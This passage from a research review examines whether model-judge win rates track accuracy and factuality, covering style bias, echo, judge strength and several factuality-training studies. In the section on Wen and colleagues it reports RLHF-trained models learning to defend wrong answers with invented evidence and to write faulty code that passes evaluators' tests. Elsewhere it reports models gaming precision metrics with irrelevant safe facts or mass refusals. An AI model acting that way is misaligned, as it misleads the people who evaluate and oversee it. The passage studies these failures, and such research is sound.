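Only the weakest judge improved with retrieved papers. Ji and colleagues count equal scores as failures, so some of the decline may be due to ties rather than preferences for the weaker idea. A judge that compared the two ideas directly might do better. The retrieved abstracts also gave general background and did not address particular claims. A judge that can look up doubtful statements is more likely to catch false ones.

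Telling the judges to allow for style raised the average across the four judges and all three settings only from 55% to 57%. Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the style of each text and flag it for the judge, which raised the average to 90%.

A judge can misjudge an answer for reasons other than style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines 72 mathematics solutions by real students that a model judge had badly misgraded. The researchers rewrote each solution in a tidy, standard form and kept the student's reasoning. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by a wide margin. The errors came from its difficulty in following the students' reasoning, so correcting for tone, length or formatting would not fix them.

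## Whether win-rate rankings match accuracy on questions with known answers

Altering one answer shows which changes a judge reacts to, but a leaderboard combines thousands of verdicts, and their errors may cancel out. When questions have an answer key, researchers can check whether the models that win the most comparisons also answer correctly most often. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that pairwise rankings closely match accuracy. By contrast, Feuer and colleagues found that preference benchmarks agree with one another more than with tests that have answer keys.

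### Benchmarks turned into comparisons

Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out an answer. The judge, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers to the same question without the answer key and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these verdicts and compared the resulting ranking of models with their ranking by accuracy.

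| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 492 | 12 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 126 | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20.0% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so 6.0% means four pairs in the wrong order. Averaged over the five benchmarks, a plain win rate over all opponents put about 11% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for Bradley–Terry scores.

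SimpleQA is the hardest case because the judge knows so few of the answers. When gpt-oss-20b took the test itself, it got only 4.9% right. Its comparisons still ordered 80% of the model pairs correctly, while a random ranking would get about half of them right. Remeli and Hardt also had it grade each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ranking based on those grades put 38% of pairs in the wrong order. Results for other judges on SimpleQA varied widely:

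| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs in the wrong order, comparing answers | Pairs in the wrong order, grading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b (Google) | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Comparing worked better than grading for three of the four weak judges, but phi-4's comparisons produced a ranking only slightly better than a random order. The strong judge, o3, did better by grading.

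Part of the advantage of comparing answers over grading them may come from how Remeli and Hardt treated refusals. Some Claude models declined to answer 36–62% of the SimpleQA questions, and these cases were left out of the comparisons. A judge that graded answers had to recognise refusals itself. Phi-4 marked 77% of refusals as incorrect, which lowered the ranking of models that decline to answer when they do not know. Gemma accepted 91% of attempted answers as correct, far too many, but it rejected answers from the least accurate models much more often than answers from the best ones, so its grades still produced a reasonable ranking.

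Even a perfect ranking does not show how accurate the models are, since one model comes first even if they all fail the test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a theoretical paper from 2025, examines methods that use a small number of reliable labels to correct a model judge's verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A weak judge may therefore be able to rank models, but measuring how often a model is right still requires known answers.

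### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In a discriminative pair, exactly one of the two answers is correct. In a non-discriminative pair, both are correct or both are wrong, so a judge has to choose on some other basis. About 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons were non-discriminative. Discriminative pairs made up 26–37%, depending on the benchmark. (The two figures do not add up to 100%, so some comparisons seem to belong to neither group.)

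With so many pairs of this kind, style could have distorted the ranking. To test this, the researchers added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for answer length, headings, bold text and lists, and for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. These corrections improved the match with accuracy only slightly. A judge may well have had such preferences, but they did not favour the less accurate models enough to change the order much.

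The researchers then ranked the models using only the non-discriminative pairs. This put 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10% when they used all comparisons, so more accurate models tended to win even when their answers were no more correct than their opponents'. Using only the discriminative pairs gave a better ranking on the two largest benchmarks, with 3.4% of model pairs in the wrong order on GSM8K and 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

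One reason is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model doesn't stop after its final answer but repeats itself or invents further questions and answers. They found it in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o never did it, while the very small Qwen3-0.6B did it 98% of the time. Since inaccurate models echoed more, a judge that penalised repetition would tend to favour the accurate ones.

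To test whether repetition itself influenced the judge, the researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer had it and appended three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, had originally chosen answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the repetition and rose to 81% when B had it, a difference of 52 points. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. The 95% interval extends to 21 points, so a moderate effect on those pairs remains possible.

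This finding limits how far the result applies to current chat assistants. If they almost always stop when they have finished, as GPT-4o did, echo can't help a judge tell them apart. The judge might still use other signs of quality, but might also use features unrelated to accuracy.

### Preference benchmarks and tests with answer keys

Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four public leaderboards. Two of these, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, measure preference, the first with human voters and the second with a model judge. The other two, HELM and LiveBench, use questions with known answers. HELM is a collection of tests from Stanford University, and LiveBench regularly adds new questions in subjects such as mathematics, code and reasoning.

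| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both with answer keys) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (both preference) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Eight models are too few to establish the pattern, although it is clear in this sample. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40, and 0.24 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. All eight models were also strong, which tends to lower correlations because small differences can change the order.

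The leaderboards also contain different questions, so a model could be better at the practical requests in Arena-Hard and worse at LiveBench's mathematics without any judge making a mistake. Remeli and Hardt avoided this problem by measuring preference and accuracy on the same questions. However, Feuer and colleagues found that the Arena-Hard ranking hardly changed when they replaced the prompts with questions from popular non-technical forums such as AskHistorians. Judges may have been responding to general ability or to a general style, and either would produce this result.

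Better evidence comes from SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which Feuer and colleagues built to measure models without a preference judge. It combines 152,380 test items from 19 existing benchmarks and scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately. About 85% of the items concern safety. The world knowledge category also covers mathematics, code and reasoning. Of its 22,550 questions, 20,000 come from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, which also supplied three of Remeli and Hardt's five tests. The two studies therefore used a similar standard of accuracy.

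The researchers used SOS-Bench to examine preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that judges prefer. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different instruction-following dataset, and applied DPO, a preference training method, using the UltraFeedback data.

| Original training data | World knowledge, before | World knowledge, after | Arena-Hard win rate, before | Arena-Hard win rate, after |
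|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 24.5 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 21.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

All three win rates rose, by between 5 and 23 points, while world knowledge scores fell by one or two points. The margin of error on each knowledge score is 0.5 points, so the losses are small but probably real. Across all six models, ranking by win rate puts 11 of the 15 possible pairs (73%) in the opposite order from ranking by world knowledge, which is far worse than any of Remeli and Hardt's main results.

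The 73% comes from six closely related models of one size, so it does not describe leaderboards in general. Preference training also does not always reduce knowledge. Of the five methods Feuer and colleagues tried on the UltraChat model, one, ORPO, raised the win rate without lowering world knowledge.

### How the less accurate model can win

Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and another 60%, with independent errors, and the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs where only one answer is correct. The table shows how often the more accurate model wins if the judge splits the remaining pairs evenly, and if the judge picks the less accurate model in 60% of them because of its style.

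| Case | Share of questions | Wins for the more accurate model, even split | Wins for the more accurate model, style favours the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more accurate model is correct | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Only the weaker model is correct | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Both correct or both wrong | 54% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| **Win rate** | | **53.0%** | **47.6%** |

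A modest advantage in style is enough to put the less accurate model ahead. The same calculation can be written as a general formula:

win rate = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × g + (s − 0.5) × N

Here c is the share of discriminative pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer, g is the difference in accuracy between the models, N is the share of all pairs that are non-discriminative, and s is the share of non-discriminative pairs that the more accurate model wins. In the example, the difference in accuracy adds 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 points, and style subtracts 0.1 × 0.54, or 5.4 points.

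A better judge would not fully solve the problem. If the judge always picked the correct answer in discriminative pairs, accuracy would add 5 points to the more accurate model's win rate instead of 3, but that model would still win only 49.6% of the time. Overlapping errors would lower its win rate further. If the less accurate model were right only on questions that the other also got right, 90% of pairs would be non-discriminative, and the more accurate model would win only 44% of the time with the original judge.

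A large difference in accuracy is much harder for style to overcome. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 30%, with independent errors and the same judge, the more accurate one would win about 65% of the time despite its less attractive style. This also helps explain how a judge that knows few of the answers can still produce a useful ranking. If it picks the correct answer in only 55% of discriminative pairs, a 50-point difference in accuracy adds 2.5 points to the more accurate model's win rate. That is enough to order the models correctly if there are many comparisons and style does not favour the less accurate one.

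### Why the two studies disagree

Remeli and Hardt's models differed greatly in ability. On SimpleQA, the three least accurate scored between 4% and 11%, and the three most accurate between 45% and 54%. Remeli and Hardt also removed models until any two differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. Relaxing this rule on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 but increased the share of pairs in the wrong order only from about 7% to 9%, though the larger set still included both very weak and very strong models. Feuer and colleagues' six models were within about four points of one another on world knowledge. By the formula, a four-point difference adds only 1.2 points to a win rate if the judge is right in 80% of discriminative pairs, so a small stylistic advantage could outweigh it.

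Preference training affects win rates through the other term, s. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings, and the standard Arena-Hard judge is a version of GPT-4, so the training probably taught the models qualities that this judge rates highly. Remeli and Hardt's list included commercial assistants, whose developers also use preference training, but no model had been trained to win these comparisons. Remeli and Hardt call the effect of such training an open question. Feuer and colleagues measured the same models before and after training, so their results are the most direct evidence that a win rate can rise while accuracy falls. Comparing two versions of one model, as a developer might, is more like their experiment than like ranking 27 models of very different strength.

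The judges also had different tasks. Remeli and Hardt's judge had to say which answer was more likely to be correct. Under Arena-Hard's standard instructions, the judge has to say which answer is "better", correcting any mistakes but also considering relevance, conciseness, creativity and missing information. A judge that follows these instructions will sometimes reasonably prefer a less accurate answer. Neither study put both questions to the same judge about the same answers, so neither isolated the effect of the question.

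Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how often GPT-4o prefers the more accurate of two answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two long factual answers to each prompt, and the researchers inserted errors into one of them. When asked only for the better text, GPT-4o chose the accurate one 63% of the time. With the Arena-Hard instructions, which also make the judge write its own answer first, it chose the accurate one 78% of the time. That raises its margin over chance from 13 to 28 percentage points, which would more than double the effect of accuracy on the win rate. Detailed instructions to look for mistakes can evidently help, even when the judge is still asked which answer is better.

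Their results also suggest that answer length affects how well judges identify the accurate answer. On pairs of short answers about a single fact, the judges were already close to the maximum score. In long answers, a judge has to notice one false statement among many true ones. Three human annotators chose the accurate long answer 77% of the time when they picked a winner, and called 18% of the pairs a tie. Findeis and colleagues then gave the model judge a tool that splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence, much like the method used to measure claim precision. The judge's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% with the simple request and from 78% to 80% with the Arena-Hard instructions.

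Each of Remeli and Hardt's questions has one final answer that is either right or wrong, even if a model explains its reasoning at length. The high correlations they found may therefore not hold for biographies, travel advice or summaries, where most claims can be true while a few are false.

### Newer judges on hard factual pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can pick the correct answer when style gives little help. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o. Judges compared every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

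Judging with the Arena-Hard instructions, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 56.6% of all pairs and 50.7% of those about general knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3% overall. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, reached 80.9% overall but only 67.5% on knowledge. Extra reasoning can help a judge find a faulty calculation, but it may not help when the judge doesn't know the relevant fact.

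Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges answer the questions themselves, and their accuracy at answering was usually close to their accuracy at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Ranking models is less demanding, which may explain why a judge that knew only 4.9% of the SimpleQA answers still produced a fairly good ranking. The answers in each JudgeBench pair come from one model, so the judge can't rely on differences between strong and weak models. A ranking also only requires the judge to favor the better model slightly more often over many comparisons, whereas JudgeBench requires the right verdict on each pair.

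Some newer judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs from 17 datasets, including JudgeBench. The best judges scored above 90% on the JudgeBench pairs, including the open model Kimi-K3 at 93.5%. The 2024 study used a different selection of pairs, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The table shows six other judges, with their results on a second set, RM-Bench, in which the correct and incorrect answers also differ clearly in style.

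| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench pairs | Correct on RM-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7% | 50.0% |

All six judges did worse when the answers also differed in style. Mistral-Small scored 29.7%, which is so low that it probably picked wrong answers because of their style. A ranking based on such a judge could place less accurate models higher.

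Cao and colleagues also asked the judges about 87 attributes of each pair, such as clarity and correctness, and estimated how much weight each judge gave them. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Disagreements between judges are partly about the facts and not just about taste. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for which was more harmful.

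The researchers then kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights from labelled examples. This raised Mistral-Small's score on RM-Bench from 29.7% to 94.1%. However, the styles in RM-Bench differ so consistently that the new weights may identify the correct answer by its style. On JudgeBench, the same method lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 81.2% to 66.2%. A correction that works on one set of questions may therefore make a judge less accurate on another.

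*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) still describes factual judging without a reference answer as an open challenge. It proposes a judge that searches the web when it lacks knowledge and gives no verdict if it remains unsure. This should make the remaining verdicts more reliable. But if an evaluator leaves the undecided pairs out of a win rate, the win rate will mostly cover questions the judge could check, and two models may differ most on the questions it couldn't.

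## What happens to win rates when models are trained to be more factual

When Feuer and colleagues trained models on preferences, win rates rose and knowledge scores fell slightly. Other researchers trained models to make fewer false claims, then used a win rate to check that the answers were still helpful. In many cases win rates fell, though they would have risen along with claim precision if judges reliably favoured the more factual answer. It isn't always clear whether the judge or the measure of factuality was wrong.

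### FLAME and its two rewards

Developers usually train a chat assistant first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then with preference training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined how both steps affect false claims, beginning with biographies written by the small model Llama 2 7B.

Training a model on more factual text can make it less factual. Lin and colleagues gave a model relevant documents to read, which raised the claim precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when they trained the same model to imitate these better biographies without the documents, its precision fell to 35.7%, below the original 39.1%. Preference training that favoured the better biographies over those it wrote without documents lowered precision to 23.5% and raised the number of unsupported claims per biography from 22 to 35. This is probably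 because the better biographies contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to make claims without knowing whether they were true. Preference training raised precision to 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the model itself and the one with higher claim precision was preferred.

FLAME applies this lesson to the general training of a larger model, Llama 2 70B. The model first sorts instructions by whether they call for a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates its own earlier answers to the factual instructions and human answers to the rest. Preference training then uses two separate rewards:

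- For every instruction, the model scores its own answers on how well they follow the instruction.
- For factual instructions, a second system also scores each answer by its claim precision, with retrieved documents as the evidence.

Lin and colleagues use each reward to build separate pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They discard a factuality pair if its answers differ by more than 0.5 on the instruction-following reward, presumably so that training on the pair affects little besides factuality.

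On 183 biographies, FLAME reached a claim precision of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for the same model after standard training. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, it had a win rate of 51.2% against the standard model. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 55%, which is evidence that the gain in factuality came with little loss of helpfulness, but not that it made the answers more helpful. The test could hardly have detected a gain in helpfulness, because only 241 of the 805 prompts ask for facts. If FLAME had won 60% of the comparisons on those prompts and 50% on the others, its overall win rate would have been only 53%.

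### A reward with a judge in it

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts before answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, receives a score for each one and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score for a properly formatted answer is

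reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × J

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web searches support. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

The first term is close to claim precision. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers, since an answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98. The second term rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds 0.65 × λ, while going from 40 to 50 adds 0.22 × λ. The third term covers relevance and general quality, which the other two do not measure.

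Chen and colleagues trained the model with different versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of factual questions. For the final win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claim precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
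| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show why the judge was necessary. By precision and the number of supported claims alone, the model with the 36.9% win rate was the better of the two, but many of its extra claims were general statements with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. All of these facts count as correct in claim precision. A judge comparing two answers can see that this one barely addresses the question, so the low win rate reflected a fault that the factuality score did not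 measure.

For their main model, Chen and colleagues kept the judge and dropped the detail term. Precision rose by 23.1 points, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and the win rate was 54.4%. Precision was only 1.6 points lower than when they rewarded precision alone.

But win rates did not rise with precision across question sets. The main model's precision improved most on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, where it rose by 32.6 points, but its win rate there was 47.1%. On the easier LongFact questions, precision rose by 19.4 points and the win rate was 65.2%. A version that Chen and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs chosen by claim precision had an average precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%. On Factory, its answers contained twice as many supported claims as the untrained model's, with a precision of 50.9% against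 22.2%, yet they lost about 70% of the comparisons. The additional facts may have been irrelevant, in which case GPT-4o was right to prefer the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o may also have missed errors in the untrained model's answers to these hard questions. The study had no human judges to settle this.

Chen and colleagues also compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with similar models that did not reason before answering. QwQ-32B had a win rate of 68.0% against Qwen 2.5 32B, although its claim precision was 13 points lower. It gave more supported claims per answer, so some readers might reasonably prefer it. DeepSeek-R1 won 55.0% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, even though its claim precision was 10 points lower and it also gave fewer supported claims.

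### Precision, coverage and the number of false claims

A model can raise its claim precision by saying less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by rewarding a model for stating everything it reliably knows and nothing beyond that. Before training, they had the original model answer each prompt eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important supported ones as a checklist, about 11 facts per prompt. During training, three rewards then applied to each new answer:

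- **Recall:** the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- **Precision:** of the checklist facts that the answer either states correctly or contradicts, the share it states correctly.
- **Truth:** the average score that a small model, trained on the checked claims, gives to all the claims in the answer.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, and the win rates compare each trained model with the original. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in both orders, ranking them on factuality and comprehensiveness. The table shows the results as Li and colleagues gave more weight to factuality.

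| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | LongFact: claim precision | LongFact: win rate | Factory: claim precision | Factory: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.2% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 68.9% | 96.4% | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 70.4% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 79.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues chose the weights in the third row as the best balance. On both sets of questions, the most precise model had the lowest win rate, even though the judge was told to consider factuality.

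On LongFact, this model also gave fewer supported claims than the others, so its answers may have been less useful. That explanation doesn't work for Factory, where the models in the first and last rows both had a coverage of 0.243, or about 16 supported claims per answer. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1. Given their precision, the first model must have made roughly 43 unsupported claims per answer and the last roughly 16. Yet the last model won 15.3% of its comparisons with the original model, while the first won 81.5%.

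Caution is warranted because a claim can be true without Wikipedia supporting it, and a model that learned only to avoid falsehoods may have filled its answers with safe generalities, like the facts about immigration law. Still, its answers would have to contain a great deal of irrelevant material to justify such a large gap, and a judge that cannot check obscure facts may have favoured the answers that seemed more thorough.

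A high win rate can also accompany a very small gain in precision. Li and colleagues applied a similar reward to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already had the usual assistant training. The resulting model had a win rate of 97.6% against the original on LongFact. Claim precision rose by only 2 points, from 78.8% to 80.8%, while the coverage score rose by two thirds. The win rate therefore probably reflects the larger number of facts much more than the slightly lower error rate.

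### The 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues. They first repeated each method in something close to its original setting. For FLAME, they trained four versions of Llama 2 70B, with these results on biographies and AlpacaEval:

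| Training | Claim precision, published | Claim precision, reproduced | Win rate against standard training, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first step only | 44.7% | 53.9% | 26.1% |
| Standard, both steps | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| FLAME, first step only | 49.5% | 54.6% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both steps | 47.9% | 54.2% | 37.7% |

In this reproduction, FLAME was again more factual than standard training, though by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. But it was clearly less preferred, with a win rate of 37.7% compared with the published 51.2%. Correcting for length raised the win rate only to 38.6%, so shorter answers don't explain the loss. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, since it is about 3 points with 805 prompts.

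The cause of the difference is uncertain. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues used others. OpenAI had also retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo used as the original judge, so a newer version replaced it. Each model came from a single training run. The result casts doubt on the claim that FLAME improves factuality without reducing helpfulness, but it does not show that the original measurement was wrong.

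Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. No method clearly beat the untrained model overall. Only two gains were statistically significant. One was a small improvement, of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a combined measure of precision and coverage. The other was an artefact of very short answers. A method called FAITH had trained the model on short quiz answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. It had the highest claim precision of all, even though its biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims.

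This second comparison disadvantaged some methods more than others. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with a published gain of 21. They regard this as a test of the reduced training budget, not of the method. For FLAME, they reused answers written by Llama 2 70B, so the smaller model learned from another model's knowledge, which FLAME is designed to avoid. The comparison therefore shows that the published gains do not carry over easily to a set-up that uses less compute. It includes no win rates, so it does not show whether the trained models were more or less helpful.

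### Weaknesses of claim precision

The reproduction also gives reasons to doubt claim precision as the standard for checking win rates. Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove claims irrelevant to the prompt and then recalculated the scores. For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual prompts. The untrained model's precision also fell, from 61.8% to 49.1% on the general prompts, so factuality training is not the only cause of irrelevant claims.

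Training can encourage models to list safe facts instead of answering the question. A model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, but without the judge term, was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. Adding the judge term made no measurable difference in the short training run. At a weight of 0.1, the judge can add at most 0.1 to the reward, much less than a model can gain from a list of safe facts. In Chen and colleagues' full training run, the same weight raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, so the term may need more training to take effect.

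Repetition also inflates precision. In one biography, the claim that the subject was a community leader was repeated in slightly different words and counted as two supported claims.

Declining to answer can have a similar effect on short questions. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives a model more credit for declining than for a wrong answer, and the KnowRL paper reports accuracy only on the questions that the model attempted. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 500 questions and confirmed that this accuracy had risen, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But refusals had also risen, from 10% to 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers had dropped from nine to two.

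Scores also depend on which source the checker uses for evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. This drop is far larger than FLAME's gain of 2.6 or 5.6 points over standard training.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to check the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels, so claim precision is more likely to be too low than too high. They also confirmed only 55% of the decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant, which makes the drops of 4 to 15 points an upper limit.

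A model's win rate may fall after factuality training because the model dropped useful content along with its errors, or because it padded its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In both cases, a judge has good reason to prefer the baseline. The win rate may also fall because the judge overlooked the baseline's errors. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to report relevant supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals alongside each win rate.

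### What preference training does to correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse question of whether training a model to win comparisons makes its answers more or less correct. They used the most common form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly.

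Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's assessments of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each one, because people who checked programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

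| Task and source of reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Change in share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Reading, assessments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

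Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. With the second reward model, evaluators made the wrong decision on 58.5% of the reading questions, which is worse than guessing. Although nobody had instructed or designed the trained models to mislead, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

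The evaluators approved or rejected single answers, so these are not win rates. But one of the reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which are pairwise choices like those used to calculate win rates, and a wrong answer that persuades an evaluator on its own would probably also do well when compared with a baseline's answer. The conditions favoured persuasion, because evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. With more time, or with tools for checking claims, they would have approved fewer wrong answers. The models were also small ones from 2023.

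Later results show the same pattern for long factual answers, with smaller effects on factuality. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, the preference step of standard training raised the win rate from 26.1% to 50.0% and lowered claim precision from 53.9% to 51.6%. Lin and colleagues had originally found a similar drop, from 44.7% to 42.3%. They blame rewards that favour long, detailed answers, which give a model more chances to say something false.

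Warmth may also be hard to separate from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. Its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. They cite a 2026 *Nature* study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy and make it more sycophantic. If judges like warmth, a developer who reduces a model's sycophancy may also lower its win rate.

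Training on preferences does not have to make a model less factual. Chen and colleagues included a judge's preference in their reward, and the model's precision still rose by 23 points because the reward also included a check of its claims. Factuality is at risk when a model is trained only on the preferences of people or models that cannot tell which answers are true.

### Win rates on combined attributes: MAT-Steer

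Some researchers use win rates to show that a method improves several attributes at once. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Steer, which adds sets of numbers, called steering vectors, to a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Each attribute has its own vector, and a learned gate sets how strongly each vector affects each word or part of a word. Training also pushes the vectors to point in different directions, so that improving one attribute interferes less with another.

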